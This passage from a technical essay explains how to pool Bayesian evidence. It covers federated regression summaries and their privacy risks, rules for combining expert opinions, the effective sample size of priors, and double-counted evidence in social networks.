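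A single message has other advantages. If half the sites fail to reply, the result is still exact for the sites that replied. The server can also use the summaries to choose λ. It leaves out one site's sums, fits the model to the rest, and measures the error in predicting the omitted site's outcomes. Alsulaimawi has the sites compute and report this error, but a server that also had yᵀy could compute it without contacting them again.

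### What the sums can reveal

A summary computed from only one patient reveals that patient's record. If X includes a column of ones for the intercept, as it usually does, then XᵀX contains the sums of the other columns, which for one patient are the patient's own values, and Xᵀy contains the patient's outcome.

Larger hospitals can have the same problem with rare combinations of characteristics. For yes-or-no characteristics, XᵀX contains the number of patients with each characteristic and with each pair of characteristics. Xᵀy contains the total length of stay of the patients with each characteristic. If only one patient at a hospital has a history of cancer, anyone who sees the summary can tell how long that person stayed and which other characteristics they had.

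Luo and colleagues suggest that hospitals check their summaries before sending them and avoid any count below five. That could be difficult, since the 538 hospitals in their first study averaged 89 patients each. At an average hospital, a condition affecting 5% of patients would appear only four or five times. Leaving out small counts would also make the pooled result inexact. The researchers say they haven't rigorously tested their method against formal privacy standards, such as k-anonymity, which requires at least k people to share every identifying combination of characteristics.

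Updates put patients' privacy at risk at hospitals of any size. If a hospital sends a new summary after admitting one more patient, subtracting the old summary from the new one leaves exactly that patient's record. Alsulaimawi proposes that sites with new data send only the changes in their sums, so an update covering one patient would reveal that patient's record without any subtraction.

Adding random noise to the sums can give a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the probability of any published result. The limit is roughly a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Alsulaimawi first scales the data so that no patient's vector of characteristics has a length above 1 and no outcome is larger than 1. Each site then adds normally distributed noise to its sums, with a standard deviation of about 4.8/ε in the experiments.

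| ε | Error with one message | Error with 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.0102 | 0.0105 |
| No noise | 0.0100 | 0.0103 |

One message does better than 100 rounds when there is little noise, because the site's data are exposed only once. It does worse when there is a lot, because inverting a noisy XᵀX can greatly magnify the errors, while the noise in 100 rounds partly cancels out. The paper's formula also seems to add too little noise. It would protect either XᵀX or Xᵀy alone, but one patient can change both, so protecting the pair at the stated level would take about 1.4 times as much noise.

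These sites had 500 records each. At a hospital with eight patients, the scaled Σx² could be at most 8, and noise with a standard deviation of 4.8 would hide most of the information. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the total over all sites, would help because the sites could add noise to that total once. But it wouldn't suit a mixed model like the one in the COVID-19 study, because fitting that model requires each hospital's sums separately.

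### Yes-or-no outcomes

Luo and colleagues treated length of stay as a continuous quantity, although they say that a model for counts would be more reasonable. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient dies, researchers usually use logistic regression, in which the log odds of the outcome are a weighted sum of the characteristics. The logarithm of the likelihood is

βᵀXᵀy − Σ log(1 + exp(βᵀx)).

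The first term needs only Xᵀy, but the second depends on every patient's x in a way that doesn't reduce to a few sums. The pairs (x, y) don't form an exponential family, so, as with the Cauchy distribution, there is generally no short summary. (If every characteristic is a category, a hospital could send a count for each combination, but many of the counts would be very small.)

The hospitals can still pool their posteriors. Jonker, Pazira and Coolen (2023), in *Bayesian Federated Inference for estimating Statistical Models based on Non-shared Multicenter Data*, use a version of Dietrich's formula that lets each hospital have its own prior:

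pooled posterior ∝ prior × product over hospitals of (local posterior / local prior).

This is exact, but a posterior over five coefficients is a surface in five dimensions, and nobody can send it as a few numbers. So they approximate each posterior with a normal distribution. Hospital i finds the peak of its posterior, β_i, and the curvature of the log posterior there, A_i, which measures how sharp the peak is. If every prior is normal with mean zero, the local priors have precision Λ_i and the prior for the pooled analysis has precision Λ, then

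A = Σ A_i + Λ − Σ Λ_i

β = A⁻¹ Σ A_i β_i.

For linear regression with a known noise variance, this is the usual addition rule, because the log posterior is exactly quadratic. In the earlier example, A is 12 + 42 + 2 − 4 = 52 and β is (12 × 1.67 + 42 × 1.43)/52 = 1.54.

In other models the curvature changes from place to place. Each hospital measures it at its own peak, but the pooled posterior has its peak somewhere else. The coin from the first section shows the effect, since a coin is a logistic regression with only an intercept. Agent A saw 3 heads in 4 flips and agent B saw 1 in 6. In terms of the log odds of heads:

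| | Peak | Chance of heads at the peak | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common prior | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| Agent A | 0.693 | 0.667 | 1.33 |
| Agent B | −1.099 | 0.250 | 1.50 |
| Pooled by the approximation | −0.310 | 0.423 | 2.33 |
| Exact pooled posterior | −0.336 | 0.417 | 2.92 |

The estimated chance of heads is nearly right, but the curvature is 20% too low. A principal who used the curvature to work out the number of flips would get 7.6 instead of 10.

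Pazira compares the approximation with pooled analyses of real data. One test used a logistic regression for mortality on 371 trauma patients from three types of hospital, which contributed 49, 106 and 216 patients. All the coefficients had the right sign, but every one was closer to zero than in the pooled analysis. The largest gap was for a score that measures consciousness. Raising the score by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of death by 0.14 in the pooled analysis and by 0.18 in the approximation.

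Another test used linear regression on 1,000 nurses, whom Pazira divided at random among 25 centers. The coefficients were close to the pooled ones, but the estimated noise variance was 0.79 instead of 0.87. The approximation treats the logarithm of the variance as normal, as does *Bayesian Federated Inference for regression models based on non-shared multicenter data sets* (2024). Most of the error probably comes from the small size of the centers. Each fitted four coefficients to an average of 40 nurses, which would make its estimate of the variance about a tenth too low, and combining the estimates doesn't correct this. Sending XᵀX, Xᵀy, yᵀy and the number of nurses from each center would have avoided the error.

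Jonker and colleagues also suggest checking whether the hospitals are similar enough to pool by comparing each hospital's estimate with the estimate from all the others. In the two-hospital example, with a noise variance of 1, the slopes differ by 0.24, with a 95% margin of ±0.64. There is therefore no evidence that the hospitals differ, but with so few patients a real difference could easily go undetected.

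### Improving the approximation with a second message

The approximation is better if every site measures its slope and curvature at the same point. If the principal sends A and B the first pooled estimate, −0.310, each can reply with the slope and curvature of its own log likelihood there. Adding these to the prior's slope and curvature gives a total slope of −0.077 and a total curvature of 2.93. Dividing the slope by the curvature moves the estimate by −0.026, to −0.336, which agrees with the exact answer to three decimal places. Repeating this until the estimate stops moving gives the exact peak for logistic regression, but takes more rounds.

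Tong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Interpretable Regression Analysis for Binary Data*, use a related method for rare outcomes in a study of lasting effects of COVID-19 in 184,501 children at eight medical centers. Every center sends the slope and curvature of its log likelihood at a shared starting value. One lead center then adjusts its own full log likelihood curve so that the slope and curvature at that value match the average over all centers. The remaining error depends on how much the rest of the lead center's curve differs from the others'. For every outcome they considered, the estimates were closer to the pooled analysis than those from a meta-analysis.

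An earlier method allows the outcome to be more common at some sites than others. Tong, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed learning for heterogeneous clinical data with application to integrating COVID-19 data*, compare pairs of patients from the same site, so the site's baseline risk cancels out. With 14,215 patients at 230 sites, their estimates were within 9% of the pooled ones when fewer than 1% of patients had the outcome. Here too, whoever does the final analysis needs access to one site's patient records.

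### Choosing a rule for neural networks

A neural network can have millions of parameters, so even storing the full matrix of curvatures is impractical. Researchers often give each parameter a separate normal distribution instead. *Cost-Free Personalization via Information-Geometric Projection in Bayesian Federated Learning* (Jamoussi, Serra and colleagues, 2025) compares three rules for combining these distributions. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the two hospitals' beliefs about the slope, with equal weights and a noise variance of 1.

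| Rule | Slope | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Average the means and the variances | 1.55 | 18.7 |
| Average the means and the standard deviations | 1.55 | 20.4 |
| Average the precisions, and weight the means by precision | 1.48 | 27.0 |
| Exact pooled posterior | 1.54 | 52.0 |

The third rule comes from multiplying the posteriors, but its weights add up to one, so it averages the hospitals' information instead of adding it. All three rules give a less certain result than hospital B's alone, which had a precision of 42.

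Jamoussi and colleagues trained image classifiers on three standard datasets, which they divided unevenly among ten sites. The three rules performed about equally well. This suggests that the choice among them matters little for classifying images, but it doesn't show that any of them comes close to the pooled posterior.

Averaging can still lead to the pooled posterior if the sites repeat it and keep track of what they have already contributed. In *Federated Generalised Variational Inference* (2025), Mildner, Hamelijnck and colleagues have each site divide its earlier contribution out of the shared posterior before updating on its data again. The site then sends only a fraction of the resulting change. They prove that if this fraction is 1/M, where M is the number of sites, the shared posterior after each round is a weighted geometric average of the sites' latest posteriors.

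With two hospitals, the fraction is one half. The first round gives the third rule's answer, a slope of 1.48 with a precision of 27. In the second round, hospital A removes the 5 it has already contributed to the precision and adds its full 10, which makes 32. Hospital B removes 20 and adds 40, which makes 47. The new shared precision is the average, 39.5, and the slope is 1.52. The third round gives a precision of 45.75 and a slope of 1.53, and further rounds approach 52 and 1.54.

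Mildner and colleagues also question whether the exact pooled posterior is the right goal when the model is wrong. Some records may contain errors or come from a different population, and ordinary Bayesian updating can give them a lot of influence. Mildner and colleagues replace the log likelihood with measures of fit that limit the effect of any single record, and report better predictions on several classification tasks. A linear regression summary has no such limit. If a hospital types a 5-day stay as 500 days, yᵀy rises by about 250,000. The hospital has to catch the mistake before it computes the sums, because the principal can't see individual records in the totals.

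## Expert opinions treated as samples

Most experts can't count the observations behind an opinion. A doctor who thinks a new drug will help about 35% of patients may be drawing on similar drugs, published trials and a few memorable cases. But if the doctor can express this opinion as a distribution from a conjugate family, a principal can treat it as if it came from a sample and add it to other opinions.

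### Reading a sample size from an opinion

Suppose the doctor gives the drug's response rate a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10. For a beta distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s,

n = μ(1 − μ)/s² − 1 and ν = nμ.

The doctor's opinion is therefore Beta(7.6, 14.1), and it counts for about 22 patients. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, uses these numbers to demonstrate software for choosing priors in clinical trials. The count depends heavily on the standard deviation, and if the doctor had given a standard deviation of 0.08 instead of 0.10, it would be about 35 patients.

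A payment based on one check patient couldn't reward an accurate standard deviation, for the same reason that one check flip can't reveal how many flips someone has seen. The principal has to rely on the doctor to judge their own uncertainty.

Robert Winkler proposed adding opinions of this kind in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968). His natural conjugate method treats each expert's distribution as sample evidence, multiplies its hyperparameters by a weight w_i, and adds up the results:

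ν = Σ w_i ν_i and n = Σ w_i n_i.

The weights don't have to add up to one. An expert with a weight of ½ counts for half as many observations as their distribution implies, so the principal can use smaller weights for experts she trusts less or whose evidence overlaps. If the experts share a prior, she should apply the weights to their hyperparameter updates and add the prior's hyperparameters once.

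### Three ways to combine two opinions

Suppose two experts start from Beta(1, 1) and both report Beta(7, 3) for a coin's chance of heads. Each report is equivalent to six heads in eight flips. Adding the updates gives Beta(13, 5), as if the experts had seen 12 heads in 16 flips.

The principal could instead average the two densities (linear pooling), or take their geometric mean and rescale it (logarithmic pooling). Because the reports are identical, both methods give Beta(7, 3) for any weights that add up to one. For beta distributions, logarithmic pooling is the same as Winkler's method with weights that add up to one.

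The two kinds of average differ when the experts disagree. The table uses equal weights for both.

| | Both report Beta(7, 3) | Mean (SD) | Reports are Beta(7, 3) and Beta(3, 7) | Mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the updates | Beta(13, 5) | 0.72 (0.10) | Beta(9, 9) | 0.50 (0.11) |
| Geometric mean | Beta(7, 3) | 0.70 (0.14) | Beta(5, 5) | 0.50 (0.15) |
| Average of the densities | Beta(7, 3) | 0.70 (0.14) | Mixture with two peaks | 0.50 (0.24) |

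Each rule is right in a different situation. Adding is right if the experts saw different flips of the same coin. If they saw the same eight flips, the correct answer is Beta(7, 3). The geometric mean is right if the experts saw different flips but each counted every flip twice, because it gives each expert's flips half their usual weight. Averaging the densities is right if one expert's distribution is correct, the other's is worthless, and the principal doesn't know which is which.

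The case for averaging often starts from the idea that a group should accept any opinion its members share. *Conflations of Probability Distributions* calls this a natural requirement for combining expert opinions. Abramson, in *Some Selected Consensus Approaches*, also requires that the group's probabilities add up to one and that its probability for an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. With equally weighted experts, only the plain average satisfies all three conditions.

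Adding the experts' updates breaks the first requirement, since two experts who each forecast 0.70 produce a pooled forecast of 0.72. But that requirement isn't reasonable when the experts have separate evidence, as Dietrich's example in the first section showed. Adding the updates also breaks Abramson's last condition, because the pooled forecast depends on n as well as on the forecasts.

Averaging experts' probabilities can also fail to preserve independence that the experts agree on, a problem Abramson credits to Dalkey. Suppose two experts both consider two events independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.9 and the other gives each 0.1. The average for each event is 0.5, but the average probability that both happen is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, not the 0.25 that independence would require. This result makes sense if one expert is right and the principal doesn't know which, because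 seeing one event happen would then make the other more likely. Averaging makes less sense as a way of pooling the experts' evidence.

### The case for multiplying

In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Peter Morris argued that a decision maker should treat an expert's opinion as data. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her prior for each possible value of the unknown quantity by the probability that the expert would give this opinion if that value were true. Morris proved that for a single calibrated expert, this amounts to multiplying her prior by the expert's density and rescaling.

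A normal distribution shows why. Suppose an expert's estimates have normally distributed errors, and the expert correctly states their standard deviation, s. If the truth is θ, the probability density of an estimate m is proportional to

exp(−(m − θ)²/(2s²)).

As a function of θ, this has the same shape as the expert's own distribution, which is centered on m. If the expert isn't calibrated, Morris multiplies that distribution by a calibration function, which the decision maker can in principle estimate from the expert's record on similar questions.

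Abramson describes two assumptions behind the result. First, we learn nothing about the answer from an expert's confidence alone, such as when someone says only that they know the Eiffel Tower's height quite well. Second, if the true value were one unit higher, the expert's estimate would also be one unit higher.

The second assumption fails when experts have already used a prior. In the cold-store example, if the store were one degree warmer, agent A's estimate would rise by only 0.75 degrees on average, because a quarter of the estimate's weight is on the prior. Dividing A's distribution by the prior corrects this. Morris calls this kind of correction a calibration function, and applying it to every agent gives Dietrich's formula from the first section.

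To combine several experts' opinions, Morris multiplies their densities by the decision maker's prior and a joint calibration function. If the experts are independent, the joint function is a product of separate ones, but Morris concedes that independence is rare, even among experts who have never met. When experts are dependent, the decision maker has to find past questions on which they were dependent to the same degree. Abramson remarks that Morris's method replaces the problem of combining opinions with that of specifying the joint function.

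*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) gives two objections to logarithmic pooling that also apply to multiplying the experts' distributions. One is that any expert can veto a value by giving it a probability of zero. This can happen when the principal asks for a minimum and a maximum, and if the experts' ranges don't overlap, every value is vetoed. The principal can avoid this by using distributions that never reach zero, such as the normal.

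The other objection is that the pooled distribution can favor values that no expert considers likely. Suppose two experts give normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, one with a mean of 0 and the other with a mean of 6. Multiplying them gives a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.71. This is the right answer if the experts' errors are independent and as small as they claim, but then their estimates would differ by 6 or more only about once in 45,000 times. The principal should suspect that at least one expert is overconfident, rather than conclude that the truth is near 3.

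Logarithmic pooling has an advantage when new evidence is public. If both experts see another head, Beta(7, 3) and Beta(3, 7) become Beta(8, 3) and Beta(4, 7), and their geometric mean changes from Beta(5, 5) to Beta(6, 5). The principal would get the same result by pooling first and then adding the head herself. This property is called external Bayesianity, and it is one of the standard criteria in the literature surveyed by Genest and Zidek (1986) in *Combining Probability Distributions*. Adding the experts' revised updates, by contrast, would count the new head twice.

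Plain averages have a good record in practice. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes Winkler and Poses (1993), who thought that simple averages seemed to do at least as well as "fancier combining methods." It also cites proofs that averages of well-calibrated forecasts are underconfident. Both can be true if the experts are overconfident, because averaging then partly corrects their overconfidence.

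### Does confidence behave like a sample size?

Adding opinions works only if people with more evidence state distributions that are narrower by the right amount. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky tested something close to this in experiments they published in 1992. Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990) includes an earlier manuscript of their paper.

In one experiment, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw 12 samples, each with more heads than tails, and gave the probability that the coin favored heads. The student with the most accurate answers would win $20.

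In this problem, every head multiplies the odds by 1.5 and every tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters. Four of the samples had five more heads than tails. The last column of the table shows the difference that a principal would infer from the students' median answer.

| Heads | Flips | Correct probability | Median answer | Inferred difference |
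|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.925 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 3.0 |
| 11 | 17 | 0.88 | 0.645 | 1.5 |
| 19 | 33 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 1.0 |

The students paid far more attention to the proportion of heads than to the number of flips. Griffin and Tversky call these the strength and the weight of the evidence. Both should affect the log odds equally, but in a regression on the students' median answers, strength had nearly six times the effect of weight. For a given proportion of heads, ten times as many flips should multiply the log odds by ten, but the regression implies that the students would have multiplied them by about 1.5.

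This small experiment used only one kind of coin, but it helps to reconcile two older findings. Edwards found that people learn too little from large samples, while Tversky and Kahneman found that people, including some with statistical training, conclude too much from small ones. People who neglect sample size would be underconfident with the large samples of moderate strength that Edwards mostly used, and overconfident with the small samples with stronger effects that Tversky and Kahneman used.

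A second experiment raises doubts about subtracting the prior. Griffin and Tversky told 40 students how likely each of several coins was to favor heads before any spins, and then showed them samples of ten. For a coin with a 90% prior probability of favoring heads, five heads in ten spins should leave that probability unchanged, but the median answer was 60%. A principal who divided these students' odds of 1.5 to one by the prior odds of nine to one would get odds of six to one against heads. She would conclude that they had seen four or five more tails than heads, when they had seen equal numbers. According to Griffin and Tversky, Grether had found a similar neglect of priors among experts and non-experts, with and without financial incentives.

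People may also misjudge how informative each observation is. In the cold-store example, a reading from a better thermometer counted as several ordinary readings. Griffin and Tversky showed 50 students samples of 12 spins, each from a coin that could be one of two types. One type landed heads 60% of the time. After seven heads, the probability that the coin is of this type should be 0.54 if the other type lands heads half the time, and 0.95 if the other type lands heads a quarter of the time. The students' median answers were 0.55 and 0.65.

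A principal could ask the expert for a sample size directly. Winkler studied this approach in 1967, under the name "equivalent prior sample." She could also ask how the expert's forecast would change after seeing imaginary data. An expert with a Beta(7, 3) distribution should lower the forecast from 0.70 to 0.61 after 60 heads in 100 flips. But if people learn too little from large samples, the expert might lower it only to 0.65, and the principal would infer a sample size of 100 instead of 10.

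Groups seem to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Abramson describes an experiment by Moskowitz and Bajgier in which panels estimated quantities such as the share of Purdue students on academic probation. The members appeared to give more weight to people who had stated narrower distributions. Models that weighted each person by the inverse of their distribution's variance predicted the panels' conclusions considerably better than a model with fixed weights. This is close to how a principal would weight normal distributions by precision, but it is only a good idea if people with narrower distributions know more.

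### How many patients is a prior worth?

Clinical trial designers often need to state the size of a prior as a number of patients, called its effective sample size. One trial gave the drug secukinumab to 24 patients and a placebo to only six, because its prior already included the placebo results of eight earlier trials. Simply counting the earlier patients would have overstated the prior's size, because response rates differ between trials.

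For a conjugate prior with one parameter, the effective sample size is normally n_0, which is 10 for Beta(7, 3). *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) compares several methods that also work for other priors. The variance-ratio method divides the average variance of one observation by the variance of the prior. For Beta(7, 3) this is 0.191/0.0191 = 10.

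Morita, Thall and Müller's 2008 method compares curvatures instead. It starts from a very vague prior with the same mean and finds how many observations that prior would need for its log density to curve as sharply at the mean as the actual prior's. At 0.7, the curvature is 34.5 for Beta(7, 3) and −13.2 for an extremely vague beta distribution, and each flip adds 4.76 on average. The number of observations needed is (34.5 + 13.2)/4.76, which is again 10.

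The methods disagree for priors that aren't conjugate. Neuenschwander and colleagues give the example of measurements with a variance of 100 and a Student's t prior with a scale of 1. A normal prior with that scale would count as 100 measurements. The t prior has heavier tails, especially when its degrees of freedom are low:

| Degrees of freedom | Variance ratio | Morita, Thall and Müller | Neuenschwander and colleagues |
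|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 67 |
| 10 | 80 | 110 | 85 |
| 50 | 96 | 102 | 96 |

To choose between the methods, Neuenschwander and colleagues require predictive consistency, which means that N new observations must raise the effective sample size by N on average over the data that the prior predicts. A standard conjugate prior meets this requirement exactly if its effective sample size is taken to be n_0, because N observations change n_0 to n_0 + N whatever their values.

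Their own measure extends this to other priors. At each value of θ, it divides the curvature of the log prior (with its sign reversed, so a peak is positive) by the Fisher information, which is the average curvature that one observation adds. It then averages this ratio over the prior. On average, N observations add N times the Fisher information to the curvature, so they add N to the ratio. For a conjugate prior in the natural parameter, the prior's curvature is n_0 g″(θ) and one observation adds g″(θ), so the ratio is n_0 at every θ.

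Beta(1, 1) counts as two flips for the log odds but as none for the chance of heads, so the answer depends on the scale, as it does with Geyer's imaginary data. For the chance of heads, the rule holds only on average. After two flips, the effective sample size is 1 if they match and 4 if they don't. Under Beta(1, 1), two heads, two tails and one of each are equally likely, so the average is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2.

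Predictive consistency also doesn't determine a prior's size by itself, since adding a constant to a consistent measure gives another consistent measure. *What is your Prior Worth?* (Arena, Waldorp and Marsman, 2026) extends these methods to the Wishart distribution, a conjugate prior for the relationships among several normally distributed variables. The variance-ratio method always gives this prior a size larger than its degrees of freedom, even though each observation raises the degrees of freedom by one. With a single variable, the size is the degrees of freedom plus two, so N observations still add exactly N to it.

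Averaging the distributions of two experts who disagree can lower the effective sample size. Neuenschwander and colleagues consider an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means of −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 2. If measurements have a variance of 100, each distribution alone counts as 25 measurements, but the mixture counts as 13.7 by their measure. Morita, Thall and Müller's method gives zero, because the mixture's density happens to have no curvature at its mean.

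*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes software that offers both methods and a third that finds the conjugate prior with the same mean and variance. It warns that Morita's method tends to give high numbers for mixtures, while matching the mean and variance gives very low ones.

### Expert opinions in current trials

Trial designers don't usually add experts' sample sizes together. Williams and colleagues compared three other approaches while helping to plan a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. In March 2019, they asked three specialists for distributions of several quantities, including the chance that the new test would detect the disease six months before the existing one.

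The first approach was a plain average of the densities. The second, the Classical Method, is an average weighted by how well the experts do on test questions whose answers the organizers already know. Experts get more weight for being well calibrated and for giving narrow ranges. The third was the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, in which experts give their own distributions, discuss them and then agree on one. If they can't agree, they describe what a rational, impartial observer of the discussion would believe.

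All three approaches scored better than the individual experts, and SHELF scored best. Because there were only three experts, this is weak evidence about which approach is best in general. Williams and colleagues also cite Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a 0.1 difference in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgments. Few trials could include that many test questions, so the Classical Method's weights are likely to be noisy.

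Penn's software offers both linear and logarithmic pooling. Penn demonstrates it on an invented cancer trial in which 18 of the first 40 patients respond. One expert expects a response rate of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the other expects 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Penn pools their opinions by averaging the densities. The table compares this with the other rules, using a size for the mixture that comes from matching its mean and variance.

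| | Mean | SD | Size in patients | Estimate after the 40 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.30 | 0.080 | 31.8 | 0.38 |
| Second expert | 0.42 | 0.100 | 23.4 | 0.44 |
| Average of the densities | 0.36 | 0.109 | 18.5 | 0.42 |
| Geometric mean | 0.35 | 0.089 | 27.6 | 0.41 |
| Add the updates from Beta(1, 1) | 0.35 | 0.065 | 53.2 | 0.39 |

The average of the densities ends up closest to the observed rate of 0.45, partly because the data can change the experts' weights. The second expert's share of the mixture rises from 50% to 69% after the 40 patients, while the other two rules fix each expert's influence in advance. Adding the updates would give the two opinions more weight than all 40 patients, which would be hard to justify without evidence that the experts' knowledge is separate and their standard deviations are accurate.

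According to Penn, the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies in draft guidance from 2026 to show that a trial's conclusions hold under different priors. In this example, the choice of pooling rule changes the estimated response rate by only three percentage points, but it could matter more in a smaller trial.

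## Groups whose members share or repeat evidence

If two people have seen some of the same data, adding their hyperparameter updates counts those data twice. Suppose A and B start from Beta(1, 1) and each see 10 flips of a coin. They both see the same five flips, which all land heads. Each also sees five flips that the other doesn't, and only one of those five lands heads.

| | Heads | Flips | Beta distribution | Forecast |
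|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 | 10 | (7, 5) | 0.58 |
| Agent B | 6 | 10 | (7, 5) | 0.58 |
| Updates added | 12 | 20 | (13, 9) | 0.59 |
| Correct pool | 7 | 15 | (8, 9) | 0.47 |

The correct forecast is lower than both agents' forecasts. They agree that heads is more likely only because they saw the same five heads. The ten flips they saw separately included eight tails.

To correct the sum, the principal subtracts the shared update once. Let (ν_S, n_S) be the hyperparameters of someone who saw only the shared flips. Then

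ν = ν_0 + (ν_A − ν_0) + (ν_B − ν_0) − (ν_S − ν_0) = ν_A + ν_B − ν_S,

and n follows the same rule. Here (ν_S, n_S) is (6, 7), so ν is 7 + 7 − 6 = 8 and n is 12 + 12 − 7 = 17. Ahmed (2019), in *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations*, gives the general version, which multiplies the two posteriors and divides by the posterior based on the common information. Dietrich's formula for two people is the case where they have only the prior in common. With three agents, the principal has to subtract the overlap of each pair and add back whatever all three saw.

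She can't work out the correction from the two posteriors. All of these cases would lead A and B to report Beta(7, 5):

| Flips that both saw | Correct pool | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 heads in 20 | 0.59 |
| Five, all heads | 7 heads in 15 | 0.47 |
| Five, with one head | 11 heads in 15 | 0.71 |
| All ten | 6 heads in 10 | 0.58 |

Even if she knows that five flips overlap, she also needs to know how they landed.

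### When people keep exchanging estimates

People's separate data can become shared once they start talking. *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (Rahimian and Jadbabaie, 2016) studies a network of people who each see private data, announce their best estimate, hear their neighbors' estimates and revise their own. Everyone knows their neighbors' priors and sample sizes, so they can work back from an estimate to the data. If someone who saw 10 flips forecasts 7/12, then n is 12 and ν is 7, and subtracting the prior leaves six heads. A coin forecast wouldn't reveal this without the sample size. Because the private data are independent given θ, each person can add their neighbors' data to their own, so their estimate after the first exchange is exactly the one they would reach by seeing all of that data directly.

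In the second round, each estimate includes other people's data. To interpret it correctly, a person must remember every earlier estimate and work out who heard whom. Rahimian and Jadbabaie assume that people instead reuse their formula from the first round, as if each new estimate reflected only the neighbor's private data.

Suppose A, B and C stand in a line, so that B hears both others but A and C hear only B. They have taken equal numbers of temperature readings, with averages of 1, 4 and 1, and their priors are flat. Under the formula, each person then averages their own estimate with those they hear.

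| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| After one exchange | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| After two | 2.25 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| After three | 2.29 | 2.28 | 2.29 |

The average of all the data is 2. B reaches it after one exchange but then moves away from it, because A's and C's new estimates include B's readings. The group settles on 2.29, which weights the averages of A, B and C by 2, 3 and 2, the number of people each of them hears, including themselves.

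Rahimian and Jadbabaie show exactly when such a group reaches the best answer. Information must be able to travel from any member to any other, and two totals must be the same for every member. The first is the number of observations held by the member and the people that member hears, and the second is the number held by the member and the people who hear that member. If everyone has the same amount of data, it is enough that all members hear, and are heard by, the same number of people, as in a ring.

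Unequal samples can prevent this. If one member of a ring of four has ten observations and the others have one each, the member opposite the one with ten gets 2% of the weight instead of 8%. A group in which everyone hears everyone always meets the condition.

These results also require flat priors. Suppose two people start from Beta(1, 1) and see 10 flips each, one with six heads and the other with two. After one exchange, both correctly forecast a 9/22 chance of heads, or 0.41. The formula treats every report as one-sixth prior, but the new forecast is only one-eleventh prior, so further exchanges subtract too much of the prior. The forecast moves to 0.40, then 0.39, and its distance from 0.5 grows by 9% each round. After 20 more rounds, the forecast would be negative.

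### Becoming certain from a few observations

The repeated counting is worse when people exchange complete beliefs about a short list of possibilities and each person multiplies their own belief by their neighbors'. The earlier coin has either an 80% or a 20% chance of heads, so each head in excess of tails multiplies the odds in favor of 80% by four. Suppose A and C, at the ends of the line, have each seen two more tails than heads, and B has seen three more heads than tails.

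| Heads minus tails, as each person counts them | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| After one exchange | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| After two | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After four | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| After five | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Together they have seen one more tail than head, so the odds should be four to one in favor of the 20% coin. But after five exchanges, B gives odds of 16,384 to one in favor of the 80% coin.

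After t exchanges, A has counted C's evidence once for every t-step route from C to A, including routes that stay in place for some steps. The number of routes grows exponentially with t, and more of them start from people in central positions. In the long run, B's evidence counts 1.41 times as much as A's or C's, which is enough to reverse the conclusion. Rahimian and Jadbabaie prove that everyone in such a group becomes certain of whichever possibility the weighted evidence favors, unless there is a tie. In a balanced network, where everyone hears and is heard by the same number of people, this possibility is the most likely one given all the data, but the certainty is still unjustified.

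People seem to count repeated evidence more than once. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) reports an experiment in which participants guessed in turn, using a private signal and some of their predecessors' guesses, and were paid more for accuracy. In 130 sparse networks, the last fifth of participants were right 12.6% more often than people who saw no one else's guesses. In 130 dense networks, where participants saw more guesses, the improvement was only 5.7%. This fits a model in which people treat each guess as if it were based only on private information.

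Perfectly rational people could avoid the error, but the calculation may be too hard. Rahimian and Jadbabaie cite a result by Mossel and Tamuz for normal measurements: if everyone knows the whole network, repeated Bayesian updating leads efficiently to the fully pooled estimate. In general, though, computing the correct belief is NP-hard, as Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017) prove in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*. This means that a fast method would also solve thousands of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Even telling whether the correct belief is almost certainly yes or almost certainly no is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and the paper doesn't claim that networks where the calculation is this hard are common. The calculation is easier in transitive networks, where everyone also hears the people their sources hear.

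The simplest way to avoid the problem is to collect everyone's estimate privately before any discussion, advice that Rahimian and Jadbabaie attribute to Daniel Kahneman. This doesn't help if the data already overlapped.

### Keeping track of what people share

Much of the work on overlapping evidence concerns robots and sensors, which continually exchange estimates. Graf (2026) warns in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails in such groups.

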